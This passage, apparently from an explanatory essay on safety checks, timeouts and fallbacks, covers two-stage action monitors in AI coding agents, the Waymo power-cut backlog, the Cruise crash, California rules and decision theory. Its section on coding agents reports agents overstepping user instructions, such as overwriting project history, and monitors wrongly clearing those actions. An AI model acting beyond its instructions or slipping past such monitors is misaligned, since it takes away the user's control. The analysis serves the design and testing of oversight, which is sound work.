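10% + 90% × 2% = 11.8%

Even with a perfect slow test, the pair would still miss 10% of violations. Making the fast test stricter would help more. If it passed only 80% of actions and missed 2% of violations, the average delay would rise to 420 ms, but the pair would miss only about 4% of violations.

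A strict first check raises false alarms that a second check must clear, but the second check may also clear real violations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for such a pair of checks in the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. For most other actions, a model first answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags the action, the same model examines it again with reasoning.

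The second stage reduced false alarms on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The second stage therefore wrongly cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions it received. The test had only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

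In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this error, but designers could require explicit consent for particular commands. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists some actions that Claude Code never approves automatically, including deleting certain critical folders.

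### When the check times out

A system fails closed if it blocks an action whose check doesn't finish in time, and fails open if it lets the action through. Suppose the slow test in the example times out on 5% of the actions it receives. If the system fails open, the pair misses 16.2% of violations instead of 11.8%. If it fails closed, it blocks 25 of every 10,000 actions because of time-outs, and most of these are probably legitimate. The test is likely to time out more often on long scripts and unusual requests, so failing open could miss more than 16.2% of violations.

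Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose a time limit for the check. If the check exceeds it, the system's response depends on the action's risk. High-risk actions, such as irreversible operations and the use of tools with special privileges, fail closed (are blocked) and go to the front of a queue for later review. Lower-risk actions may fail open (proceed), but the system must log them and send them for review. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated a prototype on a small set of medical messages, but they list latency as needing further study.

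The delivery company could assign its agent's actions like this:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Fail open and log (label a customer's email) | Fail closed and try again later (send a routine reply) |
| Serious harm | Fail closed (take the booking website offline) | Fail closed and ask a person (delete customer accounts) |

Taking the website offline fails closed even though it is easy to undo, because the company loses bookings until somebody notices. Whether a call fails open or closed should depend on its details as well as on the tool, since a £5 refund and a £5,000 refund use the same tool. Small harms can add up, so if the company lets £5 refunds fail open, it should cap their daily total.

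Failing closed can cause harm partway through a task. If the agent has cancelled a customer's delivery slot and the check on the new booking times out, the customer has no delivery. The agent should therefore have both steps checked before it starts, or book the new slot first. The delivery vehicle follows the same principle when it accepts only plans that stop before or after a junction.

If the checking service is down for hours, failing closed stops the agent's work and failing open leaves its actions unchecked. Malomgré and Simoens add a circuit breaker, which switches the system to a reduced mode after repeated time-outs. In this mode, the company's agent might read emails and draft replies but not make payments.

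The agent also needs to know why its action didn't run. When a review times out in Codex, the action doesn't run, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the agent is told a time-out alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The agent can then treat the result as "no answer yet" and not look for another way to do something that was safe.

### What the agent can do instead

Unlike a vehicle at speed, a software agent can usually do nothing for a while without danger, so refusing the action is the simplest fallback. Refusal works better when the agent is told the reason. In customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, explaining refusals reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The number of refused actions that agents later carried out correctly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 34 to 48. Designers also need to limit retries. For example, Codex interrupts the agent's turn after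 three refusals in a row, or after ten within the last 50 reviews.

Replacing an action with a reversible one can achieve part of the goal while leaving time to correct a mistake. For example, the agent can save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or move a file to a recycle bin instead of deleting it. The operator can also save a copy of the sandbox and restore it after a violation, though this won't recall an email that has already been sent.

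Software can find some substitutes automatically. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes that would make a refused call acceptable, and proved that the policy allowed each changed call. They found one for 88 of the 252 calls that the checker had refused because of a wrong value, in a median of 2 ms. Most of the changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the tests had finished, so its effect on agents is unknown. A permitted change may also fail to match what the user wants. If a budget has £40 left, the policy may allow a £40 purchase in place of a £70 one, but the user may prefer to buy nothing than to buy less suitable equipment.

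A dry run replaces the real tools with stand-ins that only record the calls. Li and colleagues used stand-ins in 216 test runs of published sets of instructions and tools for agents. The tests put no live system at risk, and VIGIL raised 44 alerts, 34 of which were real violations. However, a stand-in can't show how the real system would respond, and that system's records may change before the real run. The check should therefore run again immediately before the action.

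A written plan is a simpler kind of dry run. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore a project but can't edit it until the user approves a plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. Users may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

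Asking the user for approval is most useful when limited to a few consequential actions, because people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. The request should show the exact action. In the design by Sankar and colleagues, an approval covers one action with fixed details, can be used once, and lapses if the relevant records change. If nobody is available, the delivery company's agent can leave the request pending and move on to another customer.

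## How fallbacks fail in service and how to test for it

Unlike a software agent, a driverless car that waits for a person's answer usually waits in the road, and other traffic has to get round it. On 20 December 2025, driverless cars all over San Francisco were waiting in the road like this.

### The San Francisco power cut

A substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark on major streets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had hundreds of cars in the city.

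According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and then take turns. Sometimes a car asks a staff member to confirm its choice before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that requests piled up, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Fortune describes some cars stopping short of a junction with their hazard lights on and others stopping in the middle of one. One resident saw five cars crowding the junction outside his flat.

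At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). These stops and the 7,000 crossings can't be combined into a failure rate, because the crossings include only successes, and one car could stop several times or stop away from a signal. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, told state regulators of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said the city's records can't give a complete account.

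Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The company links the pause to the city's advice that residents stay off the streets. But The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive that day and asked for the cars' immediate removal, after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

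Smith considered several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have brought down the wireless links to the cars, or the cars might have rejected everything the staff recommended. Waymo might also have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests when there were more than its staff could handle. This last explanation best fits Waymo's account of a backlog. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their software treats every car as a separate case.

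### How a backlog grows

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose a hypothetical staff of 40 each take a minute to answer a request, so together they clear 40 a minute. On a normal day, ten requests arrive each minute. During a power cut 60 arrive, and the line grows by 20 a minute. After 30 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

If cars send 60 requests a minute and the staff can handle 40, the line grows by 20 cars a minute. After t minutes the wait is 20t/40 = t/2 minutes, so a car that asks after the fourth minute waits more than two minutes. If requests fall to 30 a minute after half an hour, the line holds 600 cars and shrinks by only ten a minute, so the staff need another hour to clear it.

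Late answers can make the line even longer, because the traffic may change while a car waits, so that it has to ask again. If ten of the 40 answers each minute come too late to use, the line grows by 30 requests a minute and reaches 900 after half an hour, when a new request would wait 22.5 minutes. Smith warns that handling requests poorly can make delays spiral beyond what the shortage of staff alone would cause.

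These figures assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate, which would take a very large fleet. In a smaller fleet the line eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose the 60 requests a minute come from 900 cars that each ask once for every 15 minutes of driving. The staff can keep only 600 cars moving, so at any moment the other 300 are stopped in the street, each for 7.5 minutes at a time. If the company parked 300 cars as soon as requests came in faster than the staff could handle them, it would get about as much driving done and block far fewer streets, which supports Koopman's criticism.

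### What Waymo changed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and reports that the requests worked during smaller outages. After the December power cut, it began sending its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", presumably with fewer requests. It also promised better emergency plans and more training for fire and police crews.

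Sending fewer requests to staff shortens the queue, but it also removes checks on the car's choices. The safety of the change depends on how often staff used to overrule the car. If they did so once in 1,000 requests, then on an evening that would have produced 3,000 requests, about three crossings would now go differently than if a person had checked them. A company considering the same change should first look up the overrule rate in its own records.

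In May 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its messages to riders. In August the commission's staff approved a larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block streets or trolley tracks, and cited the December power cut. The staff ruled the objection outside the scope of their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars can operate safely on public roads.

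### Fallbacks that end in the wrong place

During the power cut, cars stopped when they should have cleared the road, but a fallback can also fail by moving a car that should stay stopped. This happened in the same city two years earlier. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started the fallback for that case, pulling over. The woman was under the car, which dragged her about 6 m and seriously injured her.

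Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a crash. The California DMV suspended its driverless permits, and the state's Assembly Transportation Committee lists Cruise as having lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator.

Pulling over is often a good fallback. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to describe how a failing car will come to a safe stop, including how it will move out of the active lanes where practicable. But pulling over is safe only if the software can detect what is around the car. After a collision, sensors may be damaged and somebody may be lying outside their view. It would be safer for the car to stay put after any contact with a person or an unidentified object until someone has checked around it, even though this will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily.

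Stopping on rail tracks is dangerous because a tram can't steer round an obstacle. A tram travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 1.3 m/s² needs about 87 m to stop, more than four times as far as the delivery vehicle. If a robotaxi stopped on the tracks and waited 15 minutes in a queue for help, several trams might arrive before it got an answer. A vehicle should therefore drive onto tracks only if it already has a verified plan to clear them, as it should at a junction.

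Smith has argued for years that the term "minimal risk condition" needs a minimum standard. He thinks a car that stops in an active lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, may belong in Level 3 rather than Level 4.

### What California requires

The DMV adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises. The details are in Article 3.8 and in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. Several of them concern cars that get stuck:

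| Subject | What the company must do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency crews | Have staff who know the car's situation answer within 30 seconds | How soon staff answer the cars' own requests |
| Emergency zones | Direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | How soon the last car has to be out |
| Remote staff | Describe how it assigns requests and decides how many people must be available | The number of staff for each car |
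| Communications | Monitor the link, use a redundant network and describe what happens if the link fails | Which response is good enough |
| Stuck cars | Report immobilisations regularly | How many are too many |

The duties towards emergency crews and the two-minute limit apply from 1 July 2026 to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

A company could answer every fire officer within 30 seconds and still keep its cars waiting for 15 minutes. Emergency calls can lengthen the line of waiting cars. If six of the 40 staff in the example are busy with them, the rest clear only 34 requests a minute, and the line grows by 26 a minute instead of 20. The staffing rules could prevent this only if the DMV asks whether a company's plan would cope with a citywide outage.

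### When no fallback starts

On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the company's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit. The DMV can impose a restriction immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", which the rules define as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete.

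Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, said the cars had repeatedly driven into zones where people and machines were at work. They had done so despite restrictions and corrective measures after similar incidents on 18 May. The DMV also considered an incident on Highway 280, where a Waymo car appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic.

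Paoletto (2026) reports Waymo's reply that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also restricted its freeway service in other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The California ban lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Waymo can request a hearing, but a request doesn't suspend the ban.

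Waymo had already issued a software recall in June after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area (Curry, 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Self Driving Cars 360 reported that, according to the federal road safety agency, the software could let a car enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed.

If a car keeps driving at speed on a closed road, its software has probably not detected a problem, so no fallback starts. This is more likely than the software having rejected its plan or run out of time to check it. A better fallback therefore wouldn't help. The remedy is to improve the detection of closed roads, or to have a rule that keeps the cars away from roads where they can't detect closures reliably.

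Engineers can tell these failures apart if they can reconstruct from the vehicle's log when the danger became visible, when the software recognised it, when the fallback started and when the vehicle reached a safe state. They can then look for the problem in the longest gap between consecutive events.

| Longest gap | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| From visible danger to recognition | Sensors, maps and predictions | Waymo cars in freeway construction zones |
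| From recognition to the start of the fallback | Timers, scheduling and the switching rule | Drone simulations in which the safe controller ran too late |
| From the start of the fallback to safety | The fallback itself, staff and communications | The San Francisco power cut |

In the Cruise collision, the software detected that there had been a crash but not what kind, so it selected a fallback manoeuvre that made the injuries worse.

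### Tests that provoke the fallback

Most fallbacks run rarely, so ordinary test driving reveals little about them. Engineers have to trigger them on purpose, first in simulation and then on a closed track with dummies.

One way to test a fallback is to delay the safety check. For the delivery vehicle, testers can make the answer arrive after 99 ms, 101 ms, 150 ms or never. In the last three cases, the vehicle must start braking at 100 ms. The 150 ms case also tests how the software handles an outdated approval. By then the vehicle has braked for 50 ms and slowed to 14.7 m/s, but the approved plan assumes it is still travelling at 15 m/s. If the software adopts that plan, the vehicle follows a course that the check did not verify from the vehicle's current state. Testers should also delay several answers in a row.

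Overload appears only when many vehicles need help at once, so an operator can test for it by sending its staff simulated requests and raising the rate until the wait passes a limit, say 30 seconds. This shows how many cars the staff can support in the conditions simulated. Operators may need to plan for something worse than the power cut. The Star's *After power outage, San Francisco wonders* (2025) reports fears that stalled robotaxis could impede evacuations or emergency services after a major earthquake.

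A load test can also show whether urgent requests get priority. Suppose 40 staff each take a minute per request, and 12 of the 600 waiting cars are on tram tracks or in front of a fire station. If staff answer in order of arrival, one of these cars could wait 15 minutes. If the software moves all 12 to the front, staff can answer them in under two minutes. Some of the simulated cars should block others, because staff may then have to free them in a particular order.

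In its rules, California asks companies how they test their incident response plans and gives simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples. A tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an emergency, can reveal that nobody knows who may suspend the service, but it won't reveal how quickly a queue grows.

Testers should also start the fallback from positions where the usual response is wrong:

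- on tram tracks
- halfway across a junction
- in front of a fire station
- just beyond the crest of a hill
- with a lorry close behind
- with a person lying under the vehicle

Testers can combine each position with several triggers, such as a late check, a failed camera, a lost link and a collision. Six positions, four triggers and three road surfaces give 72 cases. In some of the collision cases, testers should give the software the wrong location for the impact, as happened to Cruise. A vehicle passes only if it ends up somewhere acceptable without hurting anyone on the way. A test that checks only whether the vehicle stopped would have passed many of the cars that blocked San Francisco's streets.

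Communications can fail completely, slow down or work in only one direction, and any of these can happen halfway through a manoeuvre. Engineers may underestimate how often these failures coincide with other problems. Suppose a power cut affects one hour in 10,000 and the wireless link fails in one hour in 1,000. If the two were independent, they would coincide in one hour in ten million, or about once in 1,100 years. But a power cut can also disable phone masts. If one power cut in five takes down the link this way, the two coincide in one hour in 50,000, or about once in six years. Tests for a lost link should therefore include traffic signals without power and a long queue for help.

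A vehicle that checks its remote operator's instructions, as the delivery vehicle should, may reject all of them. Testers need to create this deadlock and confirm that someone at the scene can move the vehicle. At the March hearing, first responders said they had struggled to move stalled cars, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The 2026 rules require that remote staff be able either to let an emergency official move a vehicle or to make it move as the official directs.

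### What to record

Four measures cover most of what a buyer or regulator needs to know. In this invented example, the delivery company's 100 vehicles each drive ten hours a day, for a total of 36 million checks.

| Measure | Definition | One day's result |
|---|---|---|
| Time-out rate | Late answers divided by all checks | 36,000 late answers, or 0.1% |
| Fallback rate | Full stops for every 1,000 hours of driving | 40 |
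| False alarms | Share of those stops in which the rejected or unchecked plan was in fact safe | 30 of 40, or 75% |
| Harm per fallback | Share of those stops that injure someone, damage something or block an emergency vehicle | 1 in 100, averaged over several months |

The company should report these figures together, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. At the rates in the table, harm occurs 0.4 times a day. Suppose a software update cuts the stops from 40 to 10 a day but leaves the vehicles in worse places, so that 8 stops in 100 cause harm. The fallback rate falls to a quarter, but the rate of harm doubles to 0.8 times a day. A full comparison also has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other.

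To count false alarms, somebody has to review the recordings, as Pek and Althoff did for their 101 interventions. If there are too many to review, a random sample is enough, but it should include both quiet and crowded scenes.

The California DMV's list of what companies must report about an immobilised car is a good starting point for an internal log. It covers how long the car stood still, what the company tried and who finally moved it. It also covers whether the car was on rail tracks, blocked an emergency vehicle or station, or was within 50 m of another stuck car from the same company. An operator should add the time of each request for help, the time of the answer and the number of requests already waiting, because without these it can't tell a slow answer from a difficult problem.

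Official reports won't capture every fallback. The state's testing rules, for example, require a report when a vehicle brakes harder than 5 m/s² and slows by at least 3 m/s. The delivery vehicle brakes at 6 m/s², so it slows by 3 m/s only after half a second, or five late answers in a row. A single late answer slows it by 0.6 m/s and goes unreported. The company has to log these brief interventions itself to notice whether they are becoming more common.

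### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the delivery company provokes 300 fallbacks and none causes harm. The true rate of harm may be zero, or it may be small and the company lucky. If each fallback independently causes harm with probability p, the chance that n fallbacks all end without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

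(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials all finish without harm, the upper limit on the rate of harm is about 1% at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were higher than the limit, 300 trials without harm would happen less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the engineers knew before the test, so it need not be 95%.

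| Fallbacks without harm | Upper limit on the rate of harm | Time needed at 40 fallbacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Less than a day |
| 300 | About 1% | 7.5 days |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 75 days |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | Just over two years |

The limit rises to about 4.7/n if one of the n fallbacks causes harm, and to about 6.3/n if two do. Engineers normally fix the cause of any harm, but the earlier trials then apply to an older version of the software. The engineers have to start counting again unless they can show that the fix left everything else unchanged.

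The formula also requires the trials to be independent and to resemble the conditions the system will face. The nearly 1,600 stops in San Francisco had a common cause. They provide a lot of evidence about where cars stop, but they count as only one trial of whether the staff can cope with a citywide power cut. Waymo had handled smaller outages well, but those were easier to deal with than a citywide one.

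The company would need about 30 such power cuts without a backlog to show from experience alone that a backlog would occur in fewer than one in ten. No operator can wait that long, so most of the evidence has to come from load tests. Repeating the same simulated outage 30 times would provide little more evidence than running it once, so testers should vary the outage's size, the time of day, the number of staff on duty and the state of the phone network.

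## When a cheaper check or a worse outcome is justified

A company can use tests to estimate how often a check misses violations and how often it triggers a fallback. The company still has to decide which rates to accept, since a faster check may miss more violations and a slower one may stop the vehicle more often. Theories of decision-making with limited time help calculate this tradeoff, but people disagree about whether the calculation should determine which rates are acceptable.

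### Accepting a good enough answer

The economist Herbert Simon used the term satisficing for a way to choose without finding the best option. The chooser sets a standard, searches until an option meets it, and takes that option. A satisficer doesn't have to weigh the effort of further search against its likely benefit, which can be too hard in a complex situation, as Simon explained in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978).

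Simon described two ways to make a hard problem manageable, which are to find the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. Neither is better in general. The delivery vehicle could look for the best plan while considering only the four nearest road users, or it could accept any plan that stays at least 1.5 m from all 12. The second approach is usually preferable for a safety constraint because it accounts for every road user.

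In Simon's theory, people raise their standards when good options are plentiful and lower them when good options are scarce. This makes sense for someone selling a house, but it would be dangerous in a safety check. Few plans pass the check at a crowded junction, so an adaptive standard might shrink the 1.5 m clearance where cyclists need it most. Designers should keep the standard constant and accept that the vehicle will make less progress.

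Machine-learning engineers often combine satisficing with optimisation by optimising one measure and setting minimum standards for the others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. A designer could likewise set limits on the rate of missed violations and on delay, then choose, from the checks that meet both limits, the one that triggers the fewest fallbacks.

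### The value of thinking a little longer

The statistician Leonard Savage noticed an odd consequence of the standard theory of rational choice. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π ought to calculate the digit first, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, two computer scientists, addressed this problem in the late 1980s by treating each computation as an action with its own benefit and cost:

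value of computing = expected value of the action chosen afterwards − expected value of the best action now − cost of computing

A system should keep computing while the expected benefit of more computation exceeds its cost, then act. That cost includes whatever happens while the system computes. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) gives the example of a drone, which must spend energy to hold its position while it plans or else drift.

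Suppose the delivery vehicle is waiting to turn across traffic. The turn has a 2% chance of breaking a safety constraint, which would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Waiting for the next gap causes a loss of 5 units. Turning without a check has an expected loss of 20 units, so the vehicle should wait. With a perfect check, it would turn in 98% of cases with no loss and wait in the other 2%, for an expected loss of 0.1 units. The check therefore reduces the expected loss by 4.9 units, and the vehicle should run it if the loss from the delay is smaller than that.

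If the chance of a violation were 90%, the check would be worth only 0.5 units, because the vehicle would nearly always wait anyway. If the chance were 0.01%, the check would be worth about 0.1 units, so the vehicle should turn unchecked whenever the delay from checking would lose more than that. This conflicts with the policy of rejecting every unchecked plan, and many people would not accept an unchecked turn when the constraint protects life.

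Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) show in *Selecting Computations* that if every computation reduces utility by the same amount, the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by that amount. In the example, perfect information is worth 4.9 units. If each round of checking reduces utility by 0.1 units, the vehicle should average at most 49 rounds.

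### The cost of estimating the gain

To use the formula, a system has to estimate in advance how much a computation will improve its decision, and that estimate also takes computing time. In *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), Russell derived such an estimate for game-playing programs but acknowledged that the full expression was not easy to evaluate during a game. His program used approximations and precomputed tables. It won six of eight games of Othello against a standard program that searched six moves ahead, and examined about a sixtieth as many positions.

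A common shortcut for estimating the value of a check is to assume that the system can perform only one more computation. Russell and Wefald (1989) showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that this assumption doesn't hold in general, and Hay and colleagues note that it tends to make systems stop computing too early. Suppose the vehicle will turn only if it can establish that it won't hit a cyclist or an oncoming van. Neither check alone can change its decision to wait, so the shortcut gives each a value of zero, and the vehicle never runs either check and never turns.

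Finding the best way to use computing time can itself be intractable. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, describe a newspaper company with delivery fleets in three cities and one computer to improve their routes overnight. With five hours of computing, the company can save at most 2.5 units, for example by dividing the time between two fleets. With six hours it can save 4, but only by using all six on the third fleet. Dividing the time optimally is NP-complete, even if the company knows exactly how much each hour would save. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if each extra hour on a fleet saves no more than the hour before.

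Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid this difficulty by evaluating programs instead of individual decisions. A perfectly rational system would always take the best action immediately, which is impossible when choosing takes time. A system that eventually finds what would have been the best action is possible but may be useless, like a chess program that takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environment:

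best program = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run

Here V is the program's performance in environment E. If a check finishes too late, its answer does not count.

Designers can compare a few complete designs before deployment, each with its check, timer and fallback. They can't compare every possible program, so the best design they try may be far from the best possible. They also have to decide how to weigh a missed violation against an unnecessary stop before they can calculate V.

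### A break-even calculation

Suppose the delivery company's fleet makes a million turns across traffic each year, and the company can choose between two checks. A fallback here means the vehicle abandons the turn and stops before the junction.

| Check | Missed violations per million turns | Fallbacks per million turns |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 20,000 |
| Coarse | 5 | 1,000 |

The full check prevents four more violations and causes 19,000 more fallbacks. It is better if

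4 × cost of a missed violation > 19,000 × cost of a fallback

which means that a missed violation must be worse than 4,750 fallbacks. If a missed violation usually means a serious collision and a fallback usually means a minute's delay, most people would choose the full check.

But some fallbacks cause serious harm, for example when a stopped vehicle blocks an ambulance or a lorry runs into it. Let q be the share of fallbacks that do as much harm as a missed violation. The full check then leads to 1 + 20,000q serious harms a year, and the coarse check leads to 5 + 1,000q. The totals are equal when q is 4/19,000, or 1 in 4,750.

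| Fallbacks as harmful as a missed violation | Serious harms, full check | Serious harms, coarse check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 5.1 |
| 1 in 4,750 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 6 |

If more than about 1 fallback in 4,750 does comparable harm, the coarse check is therefore safer as well as faster. The company needs good data to know whether its rate is above that threshold. In the earlier example, 1 stop in 100 caused harm. If 1 in 50 of those incidents is as bad as a missed violation, the rate is 1 in 5,000 and the full check is slightly safer. If 1 in 40 is that bad, the rate is 1 in 4,000 and the coarse check is safer.

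To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 4,750 fallbacks result in comparable harm, the company would need about 14,250 independent fallbacks without any such harm. The counts of missed violations are even less certain. If two checks were equally good and missed six violations in total, chance would produce a split of five to one or wider about 22% of the time. One miss against five in a year's data is therefore weak evidence that the full check misses fewer violations. The company would also need to test both checks on scenes where it knows the right answer.

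### Using the full check where it matters most

The company doesn't have to use the same check everywhere. Suppose busy junctions account for three of the four extra violations that the full check prevents, but only 4,000 of the 19,000 extra fallbacks it causes. The full check is then worth using at busy junctions if one violation is worse than about 1,333 fallbacks, and elsewhere only if one violation is worse than 15,000 fallbacks.

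If the company rates a violation as 5,000 times as bad as a fallback, a year's violations and fallbacks are together as bad as 25,000 fallbacks with the full check everywhere and 26,000 with the coarse check. Using the full check only at busy junctions leaves two missed violations and 5,000 fallbacks, which together are as bad as 15,000 fallbacks.

The same reasoning applies to software agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, consider an agent that remembers a customer's address from 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably use the address unchecked for routine documents but confirm it before sending something valuable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the address is wrong, refusing to send the parcel costs £10, and a £1 check gives the right answer 95% of the time. If a parcel sent to the wrong address costs θ pounds, the expected costs are:

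- £0.10 × θ for sending the parcel unchecked
- £10 for refusing
- £2.40 + £0.005 × θ for checking and then following the result

The £2.40 is the £1 price of the check plus £1.40 for the 14% chance that the check flags the address as wrong and the agent refuses. The last term covers the 0.5% chance that the address is wrong but passes the check. The agent should send the parcel unchecked if a mistake would cost less than about £25, and check the address first if it would cost between £25 and £1,520. Above £1,520, it should refuse without checking, because the check isn't reliable enough to be worth its price.

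In simulated tests, checking every relevant memory took 62% more computation than a selective method, and 23.7% of cases still counted as harmful, compared with none for the selective method. But the selective method allowed only 44% of actions, compared with 63% when every relevant memory was checked, so some of its safety probably came from refusing more often.

The timing of a check can matter more than the number of checks. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 76.6% of its tasks when a verifier examined only the 4% of steps in which the agent was finishing its work. When the verifier examined every fifth step, covering 21% of steps, the agent solved 75.0%. The difference is small and concerns task success rather than safety, but the extra checks brought no visible benefit.

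*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a formula for whether to buy a stronger check. It is worth its extra cost if that cost is at most

λ(1 − g)μ(ρ₂ − ρ₁)

where λ is the cost of an error, μ is the chance that the agent receives faulty information, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of those faults that the two checks catch. The chance that the agent makes a new error of its own, which neither check prevents, is g. If an error costs £40, 2% of records are faulty, the checks catch 70% and 95%, and g is 10%, the stronger check is worth up to 18p more per action. If g is 50%, it is worth only 10p more, and the company may do better to improve the agent.

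### Letting expected harm decide

In the calculations so far, the best design is the one with the least expected harm. The moral case for this is that it counts every victim, including those a cautious rule can overlook. A person who dies because a stopped vehicle delayed an ambulance matters as much as a person the vehicle hits. If nobody knows in advance who will be hurt and everyone faces similar risks, the design with the least expected harm also gives each person the best chance of avoiding harm.

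Refusing to act can also harm people. In Szabo and Modgil's firefighting example, both rooms burn down if the robot deliberates for too long. A delivery vehicle that stays in the depot can't hit a cyclist, but a patient may wait longer for medicine, or a human driver may make the trip and hit someone.

Kanwal and colleagues use the term "moral regret" for the expected loss from judging with limited resources instead of unlimited ones. By this standard, a coarse check should be judged by how much worse its decisions are than those of other checks the same computer can run in time, not merely by whether a better answer exists.

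These estimates may be wrong. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts have made mistakes before and that a rational decision-maker should allow for more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coarse check's miss rate is really ten times the estimate. Its expected number of misses rises from 5 to 9.5, and the full check becomes the better choice if a violation is more than about 2,235 times as bad as a fallback, instead of 4,750 times. An expected-harm calculation can include such doubts, but only the ones somebody has thought of.

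Another objection is that the method adds up minor inconveniences until they outweigh a serious injury. If each fallback delays one person by a minute, 4,750 fallbacks cause about 79 hours of delay in total, yet nobody loses more than a minute. Many people think that no number of such delays could justify letting someone be crushed. This objection doesn't apply to the coarse check if its purpose is to prevent other serious injuries, so the company needs to assess the harm that fallbacks cause separately from the inconvenience.

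### Constraints that nobody may trade for speed

On an opposing view, some constraints should not be traded for other benefits. If a delivery company's system can't check them in time in some setting, the company can slow its vehicles, choose easier routes or buy a faster computer. If none of these is enough, it should not operate there. Its wish to deliver parcels doesn't entitle it to expose people to a danger it can't control.

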